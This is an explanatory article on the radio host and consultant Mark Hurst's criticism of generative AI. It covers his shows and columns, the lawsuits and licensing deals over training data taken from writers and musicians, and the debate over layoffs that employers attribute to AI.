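# Mark Hurst on generative AI's harms to workers and creative labor

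## Who Mark Hurst is and how the criticism of generative AI began

Mark Hurst is a New York consultant, newsletter writer and radio host. He founded the consultancy Creative Good in 1997 to help companies make their websites easier to use. Since 2017 he has also hosted *Techtonic*, a weekly one-hour show on the independent station WFMU in Jersey City, where he warns listeners about the technology industry. In recent years many of those warnings have been about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, music or code after learning patterns from very large collections of existing work. Most of what follows concerns three economic questions Hurst has raised about it: whose work went into the software, whose job it threatens, and who collects the money.

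Hurst has mentioned in his Creative Good newsletter that he was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. He later ran product development at Yoyodyne, an early internet marketing firm that Seth Godin founded and Yahoo bought. Creative Good worked on customer experience, also called user experience or UX. Its consultants listened to a client's customers, found out where they had trouble with the website and pressed the client to fix it. The dot-com crash hit the firm hard. In a 2003 talk, which Heath Row transcribed in *Mark Hurst*, Hurst, who would later criticize technology layoffs, recalled fitting out a new office just before the peak of the boom, "but then we laid everyone off."

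That talk opened the first Gel, short for "Good Experience Live", a conference Hurst ran from 2003 to 2016. According to Gel's own history, the first speakers included Stewart Butterfield, who later created Flickr and Slack, and Marissa Mayer, later the chief executive of Yahoo. Jimmy Wales gave his first talk about Wikipedia there in 2005. Hurst suspended the event after 2016 because he thought technology companies were increasingly launching exploitative products and that worse was coming. He revived it on October 2 and 3, 2026, at a roller-skating rink in Accord, New York. In *Big announcement* (2026), he named speakers including the founder of a repair café and the co-founder of a seed company, and presented the gathering as a way to push back against technology platforms "run by oligarchs with unchecked power."

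*Techtonic* passed 400 episodes in February 2026. Other stations now carry it, including WGXC in New York's upper Hudson Valley. WGXC's page *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2026) describes it as the first syndicated program in WFMU's history of more than 65 years.

### From advising companies to criticizing them

Hurst gave his fullest account of the change in a January 2021 column, *Why I'm losing faith in UX*, which divides the history of his profession into three periods. From 1997 to 2007, he wrote, companies made their products better for customers and profited from it. In his account, the decline began during the 2008 financial crisis. People from Wall Street brought a get-rich-quick mentality to Silicon Valley, and senior managers came to care more about data and algorithms than about what customers needed. In the third period, which he dated from a few years before the column, UX teams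 at the largest companies used their skills against the users they had once represented, and Hurst renamed the discipline "user exploitation."

As evidence, he recalled a 2014 talk at a large travel company, after which its design team took him aside. "We're lying to our users," one designer told him, explaining that managers regularly ordered designs that misled customers because those designs raised profits. Hurst also cited a Norwegian consumer group's complaint that canceling Amazon Prime meant working through six separate pages, each of which nudged the customer to stay. Because Amazon had once been the leader in online customer experience, he argued that such a skilled team could not have made canceling this difficult by accident.

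The column is thin as history because its three periods rest on one consultant's experience, and it has no data on how common deceptive design was before or after 2008. Colleagues who shared Hurst's pessimism explained it differently. Curt Arledge, a design director, collected several of their complaints in *How We've Avoided UX Disillusionment*. One came from Jesse James Garrett, a veteran of the field, who thought UX had lost its strategic and exploratory side as training bootcamps and in-house jobs multiplied. Arledge thought the work was healthy at his own agency. Scott Berkun, who writes about design, replied to Hurst in *How To Put Faith in Design* that corporations are not generally altruistic and hire people only to serve their stated goals. Carmakers resisted seat belts for years, and cigarette makers took decades to admit that their product was harmful.

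Berkun's point is strong against the idea of a golden age, but it weakens Hurst's complaint about the present much less, since a company that was never altruistic can still treat its customers worse than it used to. Hurst had also been criticizing Facebook, Google and Amazon on the radio for more than two years by the time the column appeared, so it is better read as an explanation of his turn than as the point when it happened.

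Hurst later applied the same test, whom a product serves, to AI. In *Let's call AI something else* (2025), he granted that digital automation can be "positively helpful" and borrowed the example of the automatic blood-pressure monitor, which relieves medical staff of a rote task, from the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. He invoked the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, to argue that automation deserves opposition when it exploits workers and produces shoddy goods. In *When is it OK to use AI?* (2026), he described his own policy, which allows occasional questions to a chatbot through a privacy service such as Duck.ai, provided that the use does not harm him, waste water and power, or send data or money to "the oligarchs."

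### What goes into a generative model

The argument over creative work depends on how companies make these systems. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Training software feeds it a passage of existing text, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or piece of a word. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word the human author actually wrote more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of words until the average error is low. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, Virginia Postrel described such a system on her Dynamist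 Blog as one that uses massive amounts of text to build a predictive model that can mimic human writing.

Many image models learn to recover pictures from random noise, guided by captions, while several music models convert recordings into strings of codes and learn to predict the next code. All of them need huge collections of examples. Developers don't program in the rules of grammar or the feel of a reggae bass line, so the model has to infer them, and anything unusual appears only rarely in a small collection. These existing works and records are the training data, and people made most of them, often for a living. In a written question to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in 2023, the US Senate said that training data represents "the labor, livelihoods, and careers of artists, experts, journalists, and scientists," as reprinted in Tim Boucher's *Referenced in Sam Altman's OpenAI US Senate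 Testimony*.

### From Botnik's songs to "AI-extruded" music

Hurst's first broadcasts on machine-made music were friendly. On October 8, 2018, his guest was Jamie Brew, a co-founder of the comedy group Botnik, which wrote songs with predictive keyboards. These keyboards suggest the words most likely to come next, based on a chosen body of text, and a person builds the lyrics by picking one word at a time. The jokes came from the choice of texts. Hurst's notes for *AI-inspired music with Jamie Brew, Botnik cofounder* (2018) link to three songs, which combine Morrissey's lyrics with Amazon customers' reviews of a home workout, the Beach Boys with Ronald Reagan's speeches, and Bob Dylan with bad Yelp reviews of restaurants on Fourth Street in Manhattan. Hurst played four of Botnik's songs, took calls, and finished with a song by a regular listener.

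The interview, about AI songwriting, followed about twenty minutes of introduction and was much lighter than the news items in the notes. Big Tech was already the target of criticism in 2018. The items covered a Facebook home camera that follows people around the room, Google's decision to keep quiet about exposed user data, and an argument that Amazon's pay rise deserved no thanks.

By February 6, 2023, Hurst was treating AI as the problem. He gave that day's whole hour of *Techtonic*, *Our AI-generated future* (2023), to "AI-extruded text and music," with no guest and about fifty minutes of his own commentary and samples. He had written a column on ChatGPT that January, but this was the show's first full episode on the new generators. It opened with *Nothing Forever*, an endless automated imitation of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that was streaming on Twitch. Skyler Hartle and Brian Habersberger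 had worked on it part-time for four years with a small team, and Hartle had told the games site Kotaku that they could now "spin up new shows or formats." Although this was a hobby project rather than a Big Tech product, Hurst still tracked who owned the tools. His notes describe Twitch as "Amazon-owned," and in their quotation from Kotaku, a bracketed "Microsoft-owned," which looks like his insertion, precedes the name of the voice software.

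Two music generators came next. MusicLM, a Google research system, produced audio from written descriptions. One sample description in the notes is for a hip-hop piece that could be used in the soundtrack of a high school drama or played at birthday parties. Soundraw was a commercial service that promised "royalty-free" music, and the notes include a tune made to the specification "Romantic, Sentimental, Sexy, Smooth, 100 BPM." Both details are relevant to the later argument about pay, because composers sell background music for films and videos, and a buyer who wants it royalty-free wants to avoid continuing payments to anyone.

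Four days later Hurst explained "extruded" in a column, *AI is creating the Play-Doh internet* (2023). He wrote that OpenAI had "hoovered up" Wikipedia, books, articles and other text, and that ChatGPT squeezed it all out the way a toy extruder squeezes modeling clay. Nobody, he argued, could tell which sources had gone into an answer or whether it was true. He described the music systems in the same terms, though he acknowledged that they were improving. The voices in MusicLM's reggae sample sang nonsense, but far more clearly than the blurred Elvis Presley imitation from OpenAI's Jukebox that he had played in 2020.

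The picture correctly shows that generative AI depends on human work, but it misrepresents how the technology works. Without human work there would be nothing to train on, and a listener usually cannot trace a generated song to the recordings behind it. But a trained model computes each new word or sound from its parameters. It can reproduce some passages that it has memorized, but it does not ordinarily draw "from a library of actual music," as Hurst wrote that MusicLM did. He also quoted the writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. That comparison is more accurate, because training, like image compression, keeps an approximation and discards the original.

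With Botnik, a person chose every word of a lyric from a short list of suggestions, whereas MusicLM produced finished audio from a sentence. Botnik also named its sources, which the audience had to recognize for the joke to work, while the 2023 systems blended far larger collections whose contents users could not see. Botnik was a comedy group raising money on Kickstarter, and the new systems came from Google and from OpenAI, which had Microsoft's backing. The use of other people's words without permission apparently didn't put Hurst off in 2018, since he raises no objection to the borrowing from Dylan or Morrissey in his notes for that show. He seems to have become alarmed five years later because companies he already distrusted were borrowing on an industrial scale, for products that might replace the people whose work they were trained on.

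During the 2023 show, a listener wrote in the program's public chat that Hurst was overlooking the probability that the content would fail because it was trash. Ridiculing the output does conflict with fearing for people's jobs, since content that nobody wants puts nobody out of work. As the output improves, the worry about work grows and the joke about Play-Doh becomes less convincing. Hurst allowed for this in his column, where he wrote that people were likely to face unemployment "if the claims come true." In January 2025 he devoted another episode, *Ken Freedman and Mark Hurst listen to AI*, to machine-made audio and the state of the technology.

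### The three criticisms and where they appear

Three criticisms of generative AI come up in Hurst's work and in the conversations he hosts. Technology companies built it on creative work taken without consent or pay. Employers use it as a pretext for layoffs and make the remaining jobs worse. Its gains go to a few technology companies and their owners, while other people are harmed.

Hurst's criticisms were only half formed in February 2023. The Play-Doh column describes AI companies hoovering up material but does not mention consent, payment or copyright. Hurst fears displacement, the loss of paid work to machines, but does not yet discuss bosses who blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The third criticism, of investors and Big Tech, is the most developed. He writes of "salivating investors" and complains that "the same Big Tech beasts as always" accept no liability for what their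 products get wrong.

Hurst's columns are the firmest evidence of what he thinks, because he writes and signs them. The Creative Good archive lists twenty issues between late April and early November 2026, on subjects from data centers and space junk to Homer, but none of the titles mentions layoffs, wages or copyright. He tends to comment on those topics in passing.

He has said much more on the radio, but the audio is harder to use. Apple's directory page for *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* shows 106 episodes, a fraction of the total, and anyone looking for older programs has to go through WFMU's playlist pages. The notes on those pages are mostly headlines and extracts from other people's journalism. A link there is evidence that Hurst thought an article worth his listeners' time, but not necessarily that he agreed with it. The listeners' chat appears below the notes and is easy to mistake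 for Hurst's own opinion. On the night of the 2023 episode, two listeners made remarks that sound like his. One asked where to send the royalty checks for AI song lyrics, and the other attributed the technology industry's layoffs to a wish to raise share prices.

Interviews need the same care, because on *Techtonic* the guest usually supplies the argument, as Bender and Hanna did in June 2025 with their book *The AI Con*. Hurst also reads other writers' work aloud. In May 2026 he performed Andrew Singleton's gloomy joke about money in the AI future, from the humor site McSweeney's. When Hurst is the guest, as on the Plutopia podcast in November 2026, the answers are his own.

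## Creative work used as training data without consent or pay

People who say that AI companies stole creative work may mean that the companies did not ask permission, did not pay, do not credit the people whose work they used, or sell products that take customers away from those people. A company can resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others. Under US law, for example, any band may record its own version of a released song without asking the songwriter, as long as it pays a set royalty. Wikipedia's editors give permission in advance and expect no money, but the site's license requires credit.

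"Theft" can also be a moral charge made without a copyright claim. In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze examined artists' protests against image generators and concluded that the generators involve a theft of labor.

### Which complaints Hurst makes

Credit is the issue closest to what Hurst has written under his own name. In his Play-Doh column of February 2023, he warned of an internet "squeezed together from unknown sources." That January, he had criticized ChatGPT for giving a single answer instead of guiding the user to several sources. Hurst objects as a reader who wants to know where a statement came from so that he can judge it. A list of sources would help him do that, and it would also help writers who ask for credit because they want recognition, and perhaps the readers and commissions that come with it.

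Hurst's objection about consent grows out of his older campaign against surveillance. In *AI is spackle* (2023), which compares AI to the cheap filler used to cover cracks in a wall, he attributes the abundance of data to "intrusive online surveillance pioneered by Google and Facebook." The column does not mention artists' permission.

His clearest example is LinkedIn. The notes for his September 2024 program *What if no one wants AI?* quote a report by Joseph Cox of the technology news site 404 Media. LinkedIn had added a setting that let the company and its affiliates train content-generating AI on members' personal data and posts, and had apparently begun the training before it updated its terms of service. The option was "already set to ON," according to the notes. They also list a Snapchat feature, on by default, that let the company put AI-generated images of users' faces in advertisements.

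Both are opt-out defaults, which allow a company to use a person's data unless that person finds the setting and turns it off. Members who never open the settings page are treated as willing, although they may not know the setting exists. Opting out late helps only in part, because LinkedIn said it would not affect training already done. By then the posts have altered the model's parameters, and engineers have no easy way to remove their influence. Still, LinkedIn members had an account, a contract and a way to opt out, unlike a novelist whose book an AI company downloaded from a pirate site.

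In *AI is spackle* and the notes for his programs on AI music, Hurst does not ask AI companies to pay for training data. His guest in April 2024 was Michael Shelley, a WFMU disc jockey who had made jingles with Udio, a service that generates songs from written descriptions. The notes for *Michael Shelley on AI-generated music* (2024) quote the historian Lewis Mumford, who in 1964 called modern technology's bargain "a magnificent bribe." The quotation suits a tool that is fun to use. The program closed with an AI song called "The Techtonic Twist." In the chat on the same page, a listener used the phrase "obvious theft" and guessed that nobody could sue because the software took only a little from each singer.

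The major record companies sued Udio and its rival Suno two months later. Hurst's guest that July was Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, and the notes for *Generative AI and the "cesspool internet"* (2024) list "AI-generated music sludge" as a topic. The last item on the playlist is "AI ripoff songs." The word "ripoff," with its suggestion of copying, comes from the headline of Koebler's article about the lawsuits rather than from Hurst. The notes link to that article.

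In January 2025 Hurst and Ken Freedman, WFMU's station manager, played a song about pushing people over in the supermarket, a psychedelic funk record with a fake date of 1967, and a chatty podcast about WFMU that Google's NotebookLM had generated. The notes call such material "online slop" and don't mention consent or pay. Hurst's main objection to the output is that it is slop. *Generative AI as pollution*, in the newsletter vennsquidink, reprints a passage in which he compares slop to plastic waste and predicts that it will "slosh, flood, cascade into our internet feeds." In a 2024 newsletter, Hurst insisted that "AI slop is not inevitable" and proposed that citizens refuse it. Paying musicians for their recordings would not resolve this complaint, because songs generated from licensed music could still be bad.

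### The argument that AI companies owe creators

The case for consent and pay therefore has to come mostly from other people. Generative models depend on work that people made, which the companies copied without permission or payment. Anyone who builds a commercial product by copying other people's work owes them something, and more if the product competes with them. So the companies owe creators a say in the matter, or money, or both.

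Generative AI companies do depend on creators' work, but this is much easier to show for creators as a group than for any one of them. In its 2024 reply to the record companies, Suno wrote that its training data included essentially all music of reasonable quality on the open internet, or tens of millions of recordings. Suno would have no product without these recordings, but it would sound the same if one singer's album were removed. If Suno divided a $100 million fund equally among 50 million recordings, each would earn $2.

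There is also good evidence that companies copied work without permission. In *Suno bad for music bad for AI*, the music lawyer John Strohm calls Suno's launch without permission, license or payment an egregious violation of the law. Literary Hub's *It sure looks like Meta stole a lot of books to build its AI* describes documents that emerged in a lawsuit by Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other writers. In one, a Meta employee worried about press coverage suggesting that the company had used "a dataset we know to be pirated." The dataset was LibGen, a huge online library of pirated books.

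An author writing in Quartz calculated that buying the 7.5 million pirated books at $20 a copy would have cost Meta about $150 million. The author's own share of one sale would have been $2.25. Meta looks cheap for not paying, but an ordinary sale would also do little for a writer who objects to the training itself.

The most disputed part of the argument is whether AI developers owe creators for copying their work to train models. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on technology, argued in 2023 that AI systems should meet the same standard as human creators, who also learn from existing work without paying everyone who influenced them. A songwriter can study the Beatles for years and owe them nothing unless the new song copies an old one, because copyright protects particular words and notes but not styles or ideas.

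Seth Godin, whose company once employed Hurst, raised a different doubt in *Kinds of stealing* (2025). He wrote that copyright mostly benefits corporations and that owners keep trying to extend their control. The Chicago Cubs sued to stop people outside the stadium from watching games, and the collecting societies ASCAP and BMI charge pubs for the songs they play. He also counted competition as a kind of stealing that society tolerates. Desktop publishing took decades of revenue from typesetters, and the web destroyed Godin's DVD-ROM business.

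Not all of the examples support Godin. ASCAP and BMI collect money for millions of songs without negotiating over each one, which AI companies have called impractical. The steam shovel put ditch diggers out of work without copying anything they had made, whereas Suno needs the recordings of the musicians it competes with. The same difference limits a comparison in Griffin Hayward's *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In* (2026), which recalls that the painter Paul Delaroche declared painting dead in 1839 after seeing an early photograph. Painting survived, and Impressionism came later, but a camera records whatever is in front of it and doesn't need existing paintings to work.

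Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, resigned from Stability AI in 2023 because the company regarded training on copyrighted work as fair use. He has given the best-known reply to the argument that AI training is like human learning. He argues that artists have always known other people would learn from their work, and accepted this because they had learned the same way. A student takes in a limited number of songs over many years, usually buys some of them, and then writes at a human pace, whereas a company can copy nearly all recorded music and sell a system that produces songs for millions of customers at once. The reply is persuasive about competition but less persuasive about consent, since scale alone does not make a permitted act forbidden.

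How much AI output competes with human work depends on whether one counts uploads or listening. The Newton-Rex interview *AI Music is Everywhere. Is it Legal?* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, opens with a report by the French streaming service Deezer that 18 percent of the songs uploaded to it were AI-generated. By November 2025 Deezer put the share at 34 percent. But uploads are a poor measure of demand. Deezer also said in 2025 that these songs drew only about 0.5 percent of listening, and that up to 70 percent of those plays were fraudulent. Fraud can still hurt musicians, because streaming services usually pay everyone from a common pool, and undetected fake plays take money out of it.

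Some AI-generated songs find an audience. In *Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) describes a raunchy AI country parody that went viral, and reports that music insiders wish they had written some of what they hear from Suno and Udio. This evidence weakens Hurst's sludge argument but helps anyone arguing in court that AI music harms the market for human music.

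### What writers want

For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2025, Katy Gero, Meera Desai and colleagues interviewed 33 creative writers about the real or hypothetical use of their writing to train a model. They chose writers who varied in genre, how they published, how professional they were and how they felt about AI.

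The writers shared three principles. They wanted to support the creative chain, in which writers draw on one another, they wanted respect for writers and writing, and they valued the human element in creative work. These principles often clashed with what they expected to happen. They doubted that they could control how their work was used, expected effects on the whole industry, and disagreed about what the enormous scale of the datasets meant for one person's contribution. The researchers concluded that the writers worried more about imbalances of power than about the technology.

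Thirty-three interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that payment would not satisfy every writer, because respect and control are hard to buy with a few dollars per book. The finding about power is close to Hurst's position, since he repeatedly asks who owns the technology.

### What the courts have decided

US law lets copyright owners stop others from copying their work unless the copying is fair use. Judges decide whether a use is fair case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new; the nature of the original; how much the user copied; and the effect on the market for the original.

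In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models. In the first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors sued the maker of Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use because it used them for a very different purpose. He also approved of Anthropic buying and scanning printed books. But he refused to excuse the company for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and let that claim proceed toward trial.

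Anthropic then faced damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if a jury found that it had broken the law willfully. It settled for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave preliminary approval that September. The settlement covered about 482,000 works, which comes to roughly $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, or $1,550 for an author who splits it evenly with a publisher. It covered far fewer than seven million works partly because the pirate libraries held many duplicates, and partly because a book qualified only if its US copyright was registered in time.

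Anthropic's payment is for piracy, so it is weak evidence of what training is worth. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could have bought a $20 copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it legally, even if the author objected.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after the Bartz ruling. He too ruled for the AI company on training, but only because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of harm to their market. He thought such training would be illegal in many cases because of market dilution, in which a model trained on books helps people produce so many competing books that the originals sell less, even if none of the new ones copies a sentence. Alsup had compared this objection to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless competing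 works.

Competition can therefore be a reason to reject a fair use defense in US law, but owners have to prove it. It helped the owner in an earlier case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a federal judge in Delaware rejected fair use in February 2025. The defendant had copied legal summaries to train a rival research tool, although that tool was not generative AI. But Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licenses as a harm, since an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use was not fair. The US Copyright Office, in a May 2025 report, was willing to count those fees where a market for such licenses exists or is likely to develop. All three rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other judges.

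In music, companies have turned to licensing. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Udio agreed to become a closed service, where users cannot take their songs elsewhere. Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether Suno's users could use their names, voices and compositions. Universal and Sony did not join the Suno deal. These agreements provide for consent and pay, but the consent to training comes mainly from record companies, which often own the recordings, and the public does not know how much money will reach musicians. During the Koebler broadcast in July 2024, a listener predicted in the chat that labels and AI companies would combine and leave individual artists without a chance.

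European law gives owners somewhat more say over consent. A 2019 EU directive allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner reserves the right, so owners have to opt out, much as LinkedIn's members had to. Courts disagree about whether a trained model contains copies. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and that this infringed copyright. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled against Getty Images on a similar question, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures.

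Lack of credit is the complaint closest to Hurst's own, and the one US law does least to address. *ARTificial*, a 2024 essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, argues that stretching copyright to cover generative AI would fail to secure consent, attribution or compensation, and could stifle innovation. Writers and musicians have no general right under US law to be named on their work, and the one federal statute that gives visual artists this right covers only originals and small signed editions. Some publishers have sued under a law against removing authors' names and copyright notices from copies. In 2024, a New York judge dismissed such a claim by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI because the site had shown no concrete harm, but another judge in the same court allowed part of a similar claim by *The Intercept* to proceed.

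## Layoffs blamed on AI and jobs made worse by it

Critics of AI's effect on jobs often blame employers rather than AI companies, and they accuse employers of three things. Displacement is the loss of paid work to machines. A pretext layoff, also called AI-washing, is a job cut that an employer blames on AI although the main cause is something else. Job degradation means that a job survives but with lower pay, less skill, less control or a faster pace.

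Suppose a publisher dismisses ten staff writers, announces that AI has made them unnecessary, and a few months later rehires three of them at lower pay to correct machine-written articles. Those three now have worse jobs. If the publisher puts out as many articles as before and software drafts them, AI has displaced the other seven. If advertising had collapsed and the publisher was going to close half its titles anyway, AI was a pretext. Both causes may also contribute. If the advertising slump alone would have eliminated four of the seven jobs, AI accounts for the other three, although the publisher blamed it for all ten.

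To find out, an investigator would compare the number of articles before and after, check whether people or software drafted them, and ask whether managers had decided on the cut before anyone tried the software. Publishers that lost as much advertising but did not adopt AI would be a useful comparison. For the three rehired writers, pay slips and job descriptions would be enough. Outsiders rarely see such records, so the public argument depends mostly on press releases, surveys and payroll totals.

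### Hurst and the Luddites

Hurst took the workers' side most plainly in his October 16, 2023 notes for *Brian Merchant, author, "Blood in the Machine"*, which begin, "The Luddites were right." Merchant, then the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times, had just published a history of the Luddites. In an essay quoted in the notes, he writes that most of them were skilled machine operators who objected to how owners used the technology to undermine their status and livelihoods.

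During the broadcast, a listener asked in the chat who would buy the goods if employers drove wages down to nothing. Hurst answered that cheap English goods were supposed to open up global markets, so "English citizens would be impoverished and exploited" while the owners sold abroad. When another listener asked about changing the minds of people who embrace AI, Hurst was not sure that the example of modern Luddites would persuade them.

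The Luddites' history fits job degradation well. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began in 1811, the stocking frame was already more than two hundred years old. The knitters objected to employers who used wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a sheet of fabric and sewn together, and who hired people without a proper apprenticeship. A copywriter who now corrects ChatGPT's drafts for a lower fee has much the same complaint. The programmer Simon Willison had avoided the comparison because he thought it was unfair. In *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I.*, Willison (2023) describes changing his mind after reading about lace frames that let one employee do the work of many without the usual skills.

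In Yorkshire, the Luddites faced displacement as shearing frames took over the work of the croppers, who finished woolen cloth by hand. The economic historian Robert Allen has estimated that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only about 12 percent. The Luddites were therefore right about their own prospects, and probably their children's, although later generations of British workers became far richer.

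The comparison with the croppers, whose work was taken over by shearing frames, fails for layoffs that use AI as a pretext, because no machine has to replace the worker. When a recruiter loses her job in an "AI restructuring," her work may simply go undone. Many workers have also chosen to use AI, while few croppers chose the shearing frame.

Hurst's notes for his December 4, 2023 program, *What tech is hiding*, include a section headed "AI deceiving you and exploiting workers," which is mostly about deception. *Sports Illustrated* had published articles under the names of fake writers, with AI-generated portraits, and a software conference had advertised fake women speakers. The section's best material on workers is a quotation from Merchant, who thought journalists should be outraged less by the prospect of being replaced than by managers who valued their work so little that they preferred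 automatic "slop." The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* announced mass layoffs in January 2024, but the immediate cause, rather than AI, was that it had just missed a $3.75 million payment for the right to use the magazine's name.

On March 30, 2026, Hurst read aloud Matthew Elefant's *San Francisco Killed New York Food Delivery*, which laments the loss of restaurants' own deliverymen. The man from Elefant's local Chinese restaurant knew which buzzer was broken and brought milk to an old woman in 5C. Then app companies came between restaurants and their customers. The essay describes a job that has lost its human side, but it doesn't discuss couriers' pay, layoffs or generative AI. The old jobs could also be terrible. In 2008 a federal judge awarded $4.6 million to 36 deliverymen from Saigon Grill, which had a branch in Elefant's neighborhood, because its owners had paid them far less than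 the minimum wage.

Hurst has no known column about layoffs that employers blame on AI. The closest is his 2025 column on renaming AI, in which he also invoked the Luddites. In his notes for these programs, he does not accuse employers of using AI as a pretext for layoffs, though he may have done so on the air. Other people have made that accusation most fully.

### Does AI make employees more productive?

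If AI slows employees down, an employer who cuts staff because of it is either mistaken or making excuses. In his notes for September 23, 2024, Hurst listed figures from an Upwork Research Institute survey, as summarized by the writer Cory Doctorow: 96 percent of bosses expected AI to make their workers more productive, but 77 percent of workers said it made them less productive.

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, surveyed 2,500 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Half were senior executives, and the rest were 625 full-time employees and 625 freelancers. Of the employees who used AI, 77 percent said it had reduced their productivity and added to their workload "in at least one way." For example, 39 percent spent more time checking AI output, 23 percent spent more time learning the tools, and 21 percent said their employers now asked them to do more. Someone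 who lost an hour to checking but saved three on drafting could still be counted in the 77 percent, so the figure is poor evidence that AI lowers output. But the 21 percent whose employers asked for more are describing job degradation, which includes a faster pace of work.

Upwork also had a commercial interest in its report, which advised companies to bring in freelancers, whom Upwork supplies. Its chief executive has since argued, on PodRocket's *The CEO of Upwork, Hayden Brown*, that AI creates more opportunities than it destroys and that full-time jobs are being divided into parts for AI and people. This change may be good for Upwork's business, but an employee whose salaried job becomes a series of short contracts may not see it as an opportunity.

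A larger, more recent survey had results more favorable to AI. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,700 US employees, half of whom had used AI at work at least a few times in the previous year. Among those whose companies used AI, 65 percent said it had improved their productivity, according to The Batch's *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), an issue of a newsletter from the online school DeepLearning.AI. AI models had improved greatly since Upwork's survey, and Gallup asked a different question.

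Both surveys relied on workers' impressions, which can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial that the research group METR ran with early-2025 tools, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Gallup's result still makes it hard to argue that most workers find AI a hindrance.

A tool can also make a job worse while raising output. In a February 2026 paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) gives a modest example from its author's job, where the internet replaced walks into the library stacks and let him check many more of the articles his writers cited. By this standard, the three rehired writers in the invented case are worse off even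 if they get through twice as many articles a day, because their employer now pays less for what they know.

### The reasons employers give

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records their stated reasons. It counted about 1.2 million cuts in 2025, of which employers attributed about 55,000, or 4.5 percent, to AI. October was especially bad, with 153,000 cuts, 31,000 of them attributed to AI. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) mistakenly put the number attributed to AI in October at about 50,000, which was roughly the AI total for the year to that point.

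The share has since grown. On their podcast in August 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026), whom Hurst had interviewed the year before, cited a study in which nearly 10 percent of that year's layoff plans mentioned AI. They think the explanation is mostly false, and said that companies often hire the same workers back. But a count of stated reasons can't show whether they are right, because it would rise whether AI displaced more people or more employers used it as an excuse.

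Employers seem to give different reasons to different audiences. Since March 2025, New York State's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a box to tick if AI or automation contributed. Nearly a year later, Bloomberg found that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked it. A company can impress investors by announcing that AI lets it operate with fewer people, but it gains nothing by telling a state labor department the same thing. The unticked boxes are consistent with the theory that companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs, although a cautious lawyer might also advise leaving the box blank when the causes are mixed.

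Sometimes journalists are the ones who blame AI for layoffs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's office workforce, but when Amazon cut 14,000 jobs that October, he said the reason was culture and not AI, at least "not right now." The company cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026. A Quartz headline about those cuts implied that AI was taking the jobs, and the computer scientist Cal Newport used it as an example of what he calls "vibe reporting."

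Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the best-known real case resembling the invented publisher. In 2024 it boasted that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. AI had evidently done much of the work, so the claim about AI was not purely a pretext, but management had exaggerated how well AI could do the job.

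Anil Dash, a technology entrepreneur and blogger, argues in *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (2026) that AI is "often an excuse for layoffs, not the cause of them." He writes that executives already wanted to cut these workers, and that they keep everyone afraid so that people will accept lower pay. For example, he argues that recruiters who sought out underrepresented candidates were laid off because their bosses stopped caring about that work, not because ChatGPT took it over.

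The example is good, but the half-million total is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes the big layoffs of early 2023, when Google's chief executive said the company had hired for a different economic reality. Whatever the real motive for cuts like those, they cannot be pretext layoffs, because the employer did not blame AI. Dash also offers no internal documents showing what executives wanted.

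Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, agrees with Dash that companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs, but disagrees about the real cause. In his letter in The Batch, he writes that companies like to attribute layoffs to AI because it makes them look smart, but that they actually overhired during the pandemic, when money was cheap. Dash had already dismissed that explanation as "bullshit" because a large organization needs spare people for new projects. Dash's argument may show that deep cuts are unwise, but a company can still have hired more people than it wants to keep. Define Design Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that economists at the advisory firm Oxford Economics also suspect companies of presenting layoffs as good news by pointing to technology instead of past mistakes.

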